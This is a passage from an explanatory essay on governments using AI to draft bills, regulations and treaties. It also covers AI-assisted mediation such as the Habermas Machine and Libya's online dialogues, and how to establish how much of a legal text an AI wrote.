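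The Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for the US Congress, tried something similar to reduce a backlog. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that less than 3 percent of the results met the service's standards. The service was also asking for $1.6 million to hire AI staff and obtain a specialised model. A summary that fails might still save time if an expert can fix it in five minutes, but the 3 percent figure is a strong reason not to publish such notes unedited.

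### General chatbots and legal databases

A general chatbot drafts from patterns in its training data and from what it finds on the web. The training data has a cutoff date and mixes laws from many jurisdictions, so the chatbot may rely on a repealed section or use a definition from another jurisdiction. According to Engadget's summary of the problems in the House, some drafts cited earlier statutes incorrectly, and others defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes.

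A system tied to a legal database uses retrieval, as the CSIS experiment with peace agreements did, but draws on an official collection of laws. The drafter can open each provision and compare it with the system's output. Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, has built such a system, AI-Quryltai, on more than 800,000 legal acts. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* reports that the system's legal module finds related provisions, looks for conflicts, checks terminology, and prepares draft provisions and comparative tables. The collection's accuracy matters as much as its size. If 1 percent of those acts carried the wrong status, the system would be wrong about whether more than 8,000 of them were in force.

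Other tools help drafters comply with a single rule. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a tool called the Byrd Bot for a plan with $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The bot searches documents and generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what can go into budget bills that pass by a special procedure. A narrow purpose makes a tool easier to test, but the Senate applies the rule, so the bot can only predict the ruling.

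Neither kind of system can determine whether State B wants a credit or a grant. A database mostly prevents factual errors, and only if the law is available to put in it. Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, pointed out in Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that Caribbean laws are often not online in one place, so an AI has to rely on news stories that mention them. She thought AI could give a drafter a good starting point for research on British law, which is online.

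### What treaties add

A treaty comes from several governments, is often written in several languages, and may be interpreted by people from any of the parties, whereas a bill usually comes from one parliament and is interpreted by one court system. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the main rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also take account of what the parties later agreed and did. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating history to confirm a reading, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to a plainly absurd result.

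The "context" includes the preamble, so filler there is risky. An AI drafting the water treaty might add a graceful line about "the growing needs of downstream communities". A's negotiators may let it pass because it imposes no duty. Ten years later, B can cite it to support a generous reading of "adequate release".

Under Article 33, each authentic language version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the ordinary rules of interpretation leave a difference in meaning, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts. The International Court of Justice did this in *LaGrand* (2001), a case between Germany and the United States. The English version of the Court's statute refers to provisional measures that "ought to be taken", while the French has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The Court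 concluded that its provisional orders were binding. The United States had already executed a German citizen whom one of those orders was meant to protect.

A model that drafts in English and then translates can create a difference in meaning between the versions in every clause. Treaties concluded at the United Nations commonly have six authentic languages, so there are 15 pairs of texts to compare. Asking the same model to translate its French back into English is a weak check, because it may turn *doivent* ("must") back into "ought to" and hide the discrepancy. Lawyers who work in both languages have to compare the versions directly.

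Even within one language, changing a small word can change a text's legal effect. The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The United States objected that this created a legal obligation, and the conference changed the word to "should" before adopting the text. An AI asked to polish the style could make the same change unnoticed.

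Some vagueness is deliberate. Two states may sign a treaty that promises "adequate release" of water because each expects to win the later argument about what it means. An AI told to remove ambiguities might replace the phrase with "at least 30 cubic metres per second" and reopen the hardest issue in the talks. Negotiators can instead ask it to list each ambiguous term with its possible readings, and they can then mark the terms they left vague on purpose. They need to fix the others before signing, because afterwards neither side can correct the text alone.

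### Four attempts

Governments and legislators have used AI on real legal texts in at least four publicly reported cases, with quite different arrangements for revision.

| Case | What the AI did | Who revised the text | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, plan reported January 2026 | Gemini to write most of a proposed rule | Department staff | One aviation rule drafted, unpublished in January 2026 |
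| Bills in the US House, reported August 2026 | ChatGPT and Claude wrote bill text for congressional staff and outside groups | Lawyers of the Office of Legislative Counsel | Errors and, reportedly, more work than a fresh draft |
| Alberta's Whisky Act | Helped with the initial drafting | Officials and legislative counsel | The minister called the AI useful |
| Kazakhstan's child-safety bill | Assessed the problem, helped develop measures and draft text | Members of parliament, invited lawyers and security experts | More than 120 amendments, now with the government for review |

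The American investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the transport plan using department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 colleagues that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual rule, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

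The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said in January that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from idea to a draft ready for the White House's regulatory review office in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he also said the department didn't need "even a very good rule" and wanted "good enough".

There appear to be no reports since then that the department has published a rule drafted by Gemini, or that anyone has challenged one in court. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with documents about a similar tool at the housing department said the Federal Register, where agencies publish rules, does not show whether the tool's recommendations had shaped any of them.

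Alberta chose an easier subject, an act that sets ingredient and production requirements for anything labelled "Alberta Whisky". The minister, Dale Nally, considered it a good test because "there's no lives that are going to be lost", and he found the AI useful for analysing data and building the foundations of the bill. This suggests that AI can help with a short technical act under full review, but the evidence is the opinion of the minister who chose the experiment, and Mondaq's account gives no figures for hours or errors.

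Kazakhstan gave its system a larger role. Dinara Zakiyeva, deputy speaker of the Qurultay and co-author of the bill, said in Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* that the platform helped develop the measures themselves, including one that would make unlabelled or unverified apps and games inaccessible to children. Her colleague Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, said in the same report that AI "does not determine the content of public policy". Both statements can be true if the members considered each measure and could have rejected it. Qazinform did not report how many AI suggestions they rejected or rewrote, which would help to show whether this was the case. The platform is still in pilot testing.

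In Alberta and Kazakhstan, the people who wanted an AI draft also arranged its revision. In the House, staff and outside groups send their drafts to an office that had no part in producing them. In April 2025 its head, Warren Burke, told a House subcommittee that the office had set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). The track frees lawyers for other work, but a bill written by a chatbot could pass through it without a lawyer checking the substance.

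### Does it save time?

When slow drafting delays a safety rule by two years, the rule protects nobody in the meantime. A small country with only a few drafters may have to choose between an imperfect draft and none. Amid a chronic shortage of drafters, Daley's association has discussed AI at several conferences, though she insists that the tool needs "a skilled artisan".

Even the US House is short of experienced attorneys. Burke reported that his office had grown from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. The attorneys who know a field best also have to train the newcomers, which slows the office down when work piles up. In the first 60 days of the 2025 Congress, requests for legislation rose 72 percent, from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier to 5,623. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI.

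Some of the claimed savings are hard to believe. The housing department learned of its tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which claimed the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. In its presentation, DOGE estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. But 36 hours allows only about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time for people to read them all. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the baseline assumptions were "wildly incorrect".

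In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, the chairman praised a tool that one member's staff had built. It summarises bills, recommends tactics for the House floor and drafts a regulatory impact statement, for less than a dollar a run. That figure covers the computing but not the time someone must spend checking the impact statement.

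House lawyers complain that checking AI-drafted bills takes more time than the drafting saves. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) traces the claim to Politico, which interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the lawyers' office. Only one of them, an anonymous adviser on the technology, said directly that repairing a bill takes longer than drafting it from scratch. This is plausible, since a lawyer given a chatbot's bill has to work out what the sponsor wanted, check every citation, and often start again anyway. But it is one person's impression, with no figures for the hours involved.

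Staff may also learn less when they draft with AI. Engadget reported that they no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. Burke's office has traditionally taught staff through joint drafting sessions, so that they can tell members whether a bill does what the members want. Those sessions are easier to skip when a draft already looks finished.

TaxProf Blog suggests that both sides could be right about different ways of working. Its author blames the trouble on making AI the only step between an idea and a text, and suspects that using it repeatedly in a conversation with experts could restore some of what Congress has lost. Nobody has tested this properly. The measure that would settle it is the total number of hours needed to reach an enactable text, including everyone's revisions. Here is how the tank bill might come out, with invented figures:

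| Hours spent | Lawyer drafts without AI | Staff send a chatbot's bill | Staff write instructions, lawyer drafts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's staff | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Drafting office | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Later corrections | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 10 |

The sponsor's staff would report that the chatbot saved them two hours, while the drafting office would report, just as honestly, that it added three hours to its own work. A fair trial would randomly assign similar requests to the three methods and log everyone's time. Lawyers who don't know which method produced a text would decide when it is fit to enact.

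The trial should also count drafts that are never introduced. In the 2023–24 Congress, Burke's office prepared 30,494 bills and members introduced 10,564. If AI makes requesting a bill almost effortless, the number of requests may rise. With 72 percent more requests, the 10-hour method would take 17.2 hours for every 14 spent before, so the office would be busier despite saving time on each bill.

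### When a court reviews an AI-drafted rule

Unlike bills, American regulations must meet the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and explain its final decision. A court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the explanation is inadequate. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) lists the Supreme Court's grounds for doing so, which include that the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave reasons that contradict the evidence.

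That list comes from a 1983 case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Transportation Department's road-safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that drivers would detach the belts, but it never considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court held the decision unlawful. Proofreading would not have fixed the agency's failure to consider that option.

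The explanation appears mainly in the rule's preamble, and one employee recalled the Gemini presenter calling most preamble text "word salad". So the department planned, with little concern about errors, to automate the part of the document where judges look for its reasons.

Using AI to sort public comments raises a similar difficulty. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule during litigation because the agency had probably failed to answer a significant objection from commenters, who had asked whether the rule would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify comments as supportive, opposed or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses it to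 categorise comments and detect their sentiment. This can help staff organise large numbers of comments, but labelling a comment "opposed" doesn't answer it, and the decisive objection may appear in only one comment out of 100,000.

No court seems to have decided how much human work an AI-drafted rule requires. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency can't meet its duties just by proofreading a model's output, but concedes that the argument is untested. An agency could reply that senior officials have always signed text that others wrote, though that reply is weaker if nobody involved can explain why the text adopts one option over another. National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm*, about AI in federal audits, notes that the Act assumes that humans make decisions and can explain them. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision,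 judges have also decided for themselves what a statute means, so an agency would get no deference for a confident reading from Gemini.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts a case in which the government failed to shift blame to an AI. In May 2026, a federal court ruled against the mass cancellation of humanities grants. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and relied on its answers to end more than 1,400 grants. The court treated those classifications as the government's own because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The ruling rested on free speech and equal protection and did not concern a regulation, but the prompts still served as evidence of what the officials intended.

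An agency that uses AI should therefore settle its aims and list the main alternatives before anyone writes a prompt. The housing department's instructions instead made eliminating rules "the default case" and asked staff to justify any disagreement. A challenger could present this as evidence that the decision was made in advance. Once there is a draft, officials need to check each factual and legal claim against its source, rerun any impact estimate, and be able to defend any model behind it. They should also answer the significant comments on their merits and keep a record of the prompts and edits. Zerzan's 20-minute figure does not include the time these steps take.

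The penalty for skipping it may change. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reported that the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges can strike down a rule for everyone. If the Court decides they can't, a successful challenge might protect only the people who sued, and an agency would risk less by publishing a weak rule quickly.

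## Using AI to find terms that several parties accept

A treaty between two states needs wording that both will sign, but each has reason to distrust a draft the other wrote. Mediators often avoid this problem by using a *single negotiating text*, a draft that the mediator holds and revises in response to both parties' criticism.

### One draft at Camp David

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. According to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, Sadat and Begin were arguing heatedly within a couple of days and stopped speaking to each other. Carter then carried proposals between them, while American officials met each delegation separately.

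The Americans wrote a draft and asked each side what was wrong with it. They revised it and asked again until they thought they could not improve it further. Begin and Sadat did not have to accept or reject the whole text until then. According to the LitCharts study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, the handbook's co-author Roger Fisher helped draft the agreement this way.

Criticising a draft is easier than making a concession. Begin could object to a line without offering Sadat anything, and neither leader had a draft of his own to defend. Each had to make one painful decision, when he could already see everything he would get in return.

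Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces Carter's corrections to one of his own drafts, on the Sinai peninsula. He moved the earliest date for Israel's interim withdrawal from six months after the treaty to three. He also struck out a promise of "diplomatic, economic, and cultural relations", but the text that the leaders signed included it.

An AI can hear each side separately, write drafts, collect criticism and revise, and it can do this for far more than two parties. But a well-worded draft doesn't show what it would cost to carry out. In the UN's Law of the Sea talks, working that out took a separate computer model. An AI also can't offer American aid, or make a personal gesture like Carter's on the last day of the Camp David talks. The US State Department's *57. Editorial Note* describes a tense meeting that day with two of Begin's colleagues about the wording of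 an American letter. Carter then walked to Begin's cabin with signed photographs for Begin's grandchildren, which moved Begin. The leaders signed the accords that evening.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt to automate these steps is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built largely at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Like Carter, it deals with each participant in private. One question takes about 15 minutes:

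1. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16, judging by that participant's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners, and the participants rank those themselves.
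5. Each participant criticises the top statement in writing.
6. The system writes and selects new statements using the opinions, the first winner and the criticism. The participants rank these too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The researchers trained the model in step 3 on earlier participants' rankings, which they broke down into pairs. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and the chance that the person prefers statement *i* to statement *j* is

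*P* = e^*r*ᵢ ÷ (e^*r*ᵢ + e^*r*ⱼ)

Equal scores give 50 percent, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73 percent.

The voting rule is the *Schulze method*, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose five people in State B discuss who should pay for the household water tanks, and the model predicts these rankings:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | state pays | shared cost | households pay |
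| 2 | households pay | shared cost | state pays |
| 1 | shared cost | state pays | households pay |

If only first choices counted, "shared cost" would come last. But when the proposals are compared two at a time, it beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins under the Schulze method. The method is also designed so that near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers, don't affect the result. If the 16 candidates included two versions of "state pays", a count of first choices could split its two votes between them and make "households pay" the winner.

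A three-to-two majority is enough for a statement of public opinion, but any party to a treaty can refuse to sign. Negotiators who use the method should therefore add "no agreement" to every ranking and discard any draft that a party ranks below it, so that the results account for each party's reservation value.

### What the experiments found

Of the 5,734 UK residents who took part, only the 200 recruited for an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023 were a representative sample. Most of the others came from a crowdsourcing site. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes all the participants as a representative sample.

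To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers put 439 people into 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to mediate. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The human mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but they were not professionals, and this experiment left out the round of criticism. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced diplomat who can revise a draft many times.

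The AI's statements were also longer, at 126 words compared with 105. Length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed the AI's statements more after adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, they were also perceived as fairer, but the panel saw no difference between the two kinds of statement in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

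The criticism seems to have helped. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People may prefer whatever they see last, so the researchers had another 245 participants compare revisions written with and without the criticism. These participants preferred the revisions written with it.

Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" to see what happened to minority views. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. They had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough because it captures which way a statement leans but not whether it contains the minority's reasons. The participants themselves drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions,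 while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

The groups also ended less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side widened by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can move the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is like one person switching in every fifth discussion. The gap didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so private mediation may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it.

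In the citizens' assembly, the team replicated the main results and found some evidence of a common shift on five of nine questions, with no change on Brexit. No participant in these experiments was bound by the result or answered to a ministry.

The system uses language models from 2022. It outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, but that is little evidence of how it would compare with 2026 models. Later work has focused on scale. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view held by one person at each table, or 100 people in total, could be left out of all 100 statements in the first round.

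To reduce the time people spend reading, writing and returning to the discussion, *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for them. In a negotiation, this adds the risk that a representative will endorse a text that the party it represents would refuse.

### Libya and Bonn

On 16 October 2020 the United Nations mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held a two-hour online dialogue with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a later project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains how these dialogues work on Remesh, the platform the UN used. A moderator asks an open question, participants write answers, and each then votes on some of the other answers. Nobody can vote on all of them, so the software infers the missing votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives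 a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent for these inferences in a recent version.

The participants had no draft agreement to criticise. UNSMIL wanted to gather young people's views before a series of youth meetings and to inform the other talks. It reported that the vast majority saw no military solution and most wanted elections as soon as possible. At a second dialogue in January 2021, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), 76 percent favoured national elections on 24 December that year. The elections did not take place then.

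These figures measure the opinions of the people who logged in, and UNSMIL did not explain how it chose those people. Libya Herald (2021) warned that the results were UNSMIL's own summary and contained no criticism of the UN, which Libyans often attack fiercely on social media.

Neither report measures any effect on the terms of an agreement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) notes that the two sides reached a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue, but a joint military commission negotiated it, and the timing alone doesn't show that the dialogue contributed.

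It is also unclear how inclusive the dialogues were. Vaswani thought that Remesh widened participation, but Altiok interviewed participants in Libya and Yemen for *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking* and reached a less favorable view. The preliminary findings were that the tools made the effects of unequal internet access worse and raised new privacy concerns. Both could be right, since an online dialogue can include more people than a conference and still leave out those without a connection. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025), by Wählisch and Kufus, who both worked for the UN, recommends combining such tools with human facilitators.

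In the second case, climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 for a project led by the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations (CEMUNE) and ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley startup. The AI generated structured questions, pointed out overlooked perspectives and combined the negotiators' contributions as they worked. The published account, the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, comes from the people who run the startup.

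They report that 91 percent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, empathy rose by 35 percent, and coordination time fell by 60 percent. These figures all come from feedback after the sessions. They don't say how many people answered, how they measured empathy, or what they compared the time with. The 91 percent could be ten people out of eleven. The negotiators were preparing their positions together, which is easier than settling terms with an opponent, and the account doesn't mention any text they agreed on.

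### Agreement through vague wording

A system that looks for the text with the most predicted support will tend to favour vague words. In the water talks, suppose it proposes "adequate release", joint inspection and a payment of 50 million. A takes "adequate" to mean the low release and, by its scoring table, expects 80 points. B takes it to mean the high release and expects 85. Both prefer this to the middle release, which would give each 65 points. The product of their expected gains over 45 is 1,400 (35 × 40), compared with 400 for the best real package.

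The parties' different readings of the agreement become a problem when someone has to open the dam. If A's reading prevails, B gets 35 points, and if B's prevails, A gets 40, so one of them ends up worse off than with no agreement. They could still settle on the middle release, but they could have written that into the original agreement.

Camp David gives some support to this objection. William Quandt (2016), who took part as a member of Carter's staff, writes that the accords resolved only the dispute between Egypt and Israel, and that the elaborate formula for Palestinian autonomy was never implemented. The Sinai text had dates and a line on the map, while the autonomy text left most of the hard questions to later talks.

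Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. In the small groups they studied, raters found the AI's statements more informative than the human ones. A statement can also record a disagreement, as in "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This partly answers Volpe's criticism, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. But the option to record disagreement doesn't help if the system still scores the vaguer version higher.

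Before they sign, the parties can test the text for vagueness by separately writing down how much water it requires to be released in a dry July. If A writes 20 cubic metres per second and B writes 40, they haven't agreed on the release.

### Misstated views

The Habermas Machine relies on people giving their honest opinions. In the tank example, the two people who want the state to pay could pretend that sharing the cost is their last choice. Every option would then lose to another: "households pay" beats "shared cost" by four to one, "shared cost" beats "state pays" by three to two, and "state pays" beats "households pay" by three to two.

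The Schulze method breaks such a circle by comparing chains of victories, each as strong as its narrowest win. "Households pay" beats "shared cost" directly with four votes, while the chain back, through "state pays", has a strength of three, so "shared cost" is eliminated. The other two options tie, with a strength of three in each direction. Those who lied have eliminated the compromise, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, they have an even chance of getting their favourite or their least favourite option.

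Rankings limit exaggeration, because a party that calls an option catastrophic still can't rank it lower than last. Human mediators hear false claims too, and lying is risky for a party that can't predict how the others will rank the options. But people who use a system repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Their volunteers had little to gain by lying, unlike a government negotiating over water, so an experiment with real stakes would be a much better test.

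### Control of the agenda

Carter's team chose what went into the American draft. The people who configure an AI mediator have similar power because they write the question, train the models and choose the voting rule. The question "Who should pay for the tanks?" leaves out the option of not buying them. Counting first preferences put "shared cost" last, while comparing options in pairs put it first. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that such choices reflect views about what deliberation should achieve.

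Choosing the candidate drafts gives even more control over the outcome, since no voting rule can pick a draft that the model never wrote. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety.

Tessler and colleagues looked for a slant and found no evidence that groups moved towards whichever side the AI's statements favoured. Outside raters also thought the AI's statements were less likely than the human ones to reflect the writer's own opinion. These findings are reassuring about one system with carefully vetted questions, built by researchers with no stake in the answers. They don't carry over to a mediator set up by one of the parties or its allies. An AI mediator does have one advantage over Carter here, because its operators can disclose its instructions and every draft it rejected.

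### Before accepting an AI mediator

A party should ask for at least the following before it submits anything:

- The full instructions and the model version, with notice of any change during the talks. An instruction to reach agreement quickly would hurt the side that can afford to wait.
- The question and the list of issues, with the right to add issues and submit drafts of its own.
- The rejected candidates. If 14 of 16 drafts contain foreign-led inspection, A knows that the problem arose before any vote.
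- The system's predictions of its own rankings, and the right to correct them.
- The aggregation rule, which the parties should fix before anyone gives an opinion.
- A list of who can read its private submissions, and for how long the operator keeps them.
- The right to refuse the final text, however many others support it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A government may therefore also have to justify the AI mediator to its own public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a starting point with a sample "system card" for the Habermas Machine, which describes the machine's purpose, the need for human oversight and what the machine does not do, such as inform participants about the subject.

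Showing both parties all the predicted rankings would conflict with confidentiality, because A could use B's rankings to work out roughly where B's limit lies. Instead, each party can see the predictions about itself, and an auditor whom both trust can see all of them. The auditor can recompute the winner and check that each clause comes from something a party submitted.

The predictions must also be about equally accurate for everyone. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may misinterpret people who are most comfortable in non-standard English or another language. Before the talks, each delegation could rank 16 drafts from an old dispute by hand, giving 120 pairs to check against the model's predictions. If the model gets 108 pairs right for A and 78 for B, B should refuse to let the model's predictions replace its own judgment.

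## Finding out how much of a text an AI wrote

A party that accepts an AI mediator can ask beforehand for its instructions and rejected drafts. Someone who receives a finished proposal from the other side, or reads a bill in an official journal, usually can't do this, so they have to judge from other evidence how much of the text an AI wrote. The table lists the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

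| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Which passages came from an AI, and what its users asked for | The proposer keeps it and can leave things out |
| Disclosure by the drafters | That someone used an AI, and perhaps for what | The drafters choose what to reveal |
| Comparison of successive versions | What changed, and when | New words may have come from anywhere |
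| Statistical estimate over many documents | The approximate AI share of the whole collection | It can't pick out the AI-written documents |
| Style of a single text | Grounds for suspicion | Frequent errors in both directions |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A full set of dated versions is better evidence of how much an AI wrote than a footnote such as "AI tools assisted in drafting".

### Records, disclosures and versions

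A *provenance record* consists of the stored prompts, outputs, model versions and edits that show how a text came about. If State A drafts its water treaty with an AI, a usable record would include:

- every prompt and output, with dates and the names of the people involved, including the outputs that nobody used
- the exact model and version, its settings, and any standing instructions from the people who configured it
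- the documents that the AI could draw on
- every later edit, who made it, and who approved the final wording

The unused outputs matter because an official can ask the same question twenty times and keep the one answer that suits her. A standing instruction such as "treat low release as the normal case" can slant every draft without appearing in anyone's prompt. If the auditor knows the model version, she can rerun the prompts. The wording will vary between runs, but she can see whether the answer A used was typical.

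Disclosure works only if drafters are willing to do it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, searched written statements to the UK Parliament and Swedish parliamentary motions, all from 2021 to 2026, for the names of common AI tools and related terms. They found no text that disclosed AI use. Alberta and Kazakhstan did announce their AI-assisted bills, but both were publicising an experiment. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, point out that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and that auditors have found agencies' inventories incomplete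 or inaccurate.

Successive versions of a text show which words changed and when. Carter's handwritten corrections at Camp David also show who made the changes. A modern file history might show that an official added 800 words in one minute. She probably pasted them in, but the history wouldn't show whether they came from a chatbot or an older treaty.

The comparison is much stronger if the AI's original output is still available. If the AI wrote a 200-word inspection clause and 170 of those words appear in the signed treaty, 85 percent of its wording remained, but the 30 words that changed may include the one that made the inspections compulsory.

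### A minister's chat history

One such record has already become public under British freedom-of-information law. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, had said he used ChatGPT in his job, and in January 2025 someone asked his department for the account's full exported history.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused the request. Its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the export mixed personal and official conversations, and that the law covers only the official ones. Separating them in the metadata file would have exceeded the cost limit of £600, or 24 hours' work. The department suggested a narrower request, for a plain-text copy of the prompts Kyle had entered as secretary of state and the responses to them.

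That request succeeded a month later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions with their full answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. Only one question was directly about policy. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT gave ten reasons and five remedies, including government grants.

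The release doesn't include dates, the model version or what Kyle did with the answers. If his department later announced grants for small firms, a reader couldn't tell whether the idea came from ChatGPT or from an official who had thought of it years before. The metadata file might have supplied the dates, but the narrower request didn't cover it.

New Scientist obtained the records in what it believed was a world-first test of whether such laws cover chatbot conversations, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025). Earlier requests for ministers' search histories had failed. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that this was because a search doesn't produce new information. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer, which is a new text. But the release was one department's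 decision and doesn't oblige other departments to do the same.

### Public records and confidential talks

Kyle's questions revealed little, but a negotiator's prompts could reveal a country's whole position. Suppose A's officials ask an AI whether they should settle for joint inspection and 50 million a year. If B reads that prompt during the talks, it won't offer 100 million. Officials who expect their prompts to become public may also stop asking candid questions, or ask them on a private account that leaves no official record. And leaders sometimes need to explore concessions privately, as Begin and Sadat did at Camp David, when they couldn't defend them at home without knowing what they would get in return.

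However, a treaty binds people who had no part in the talks, so their parliament has good reason to ask whether ministers considered alternatives to a clause or accepted a chatbot's first draft. An official who knows that a committee will read her prompts is also less likely to paste in an answer she hasn't read.

British law lets a department withhold information that would probably harm relations with another state, but the department has to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

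Much of the harm passes once the treaty is in force, so delaying publication is better than keeping the record secret for good. Before the vote, A could let a small parliamentary committee read the record in confidence and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When A releases the record ten years later, anyone can recompute the code and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the vote, but not that the file was complete to begin with.

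### Estimating the AI share of a collection

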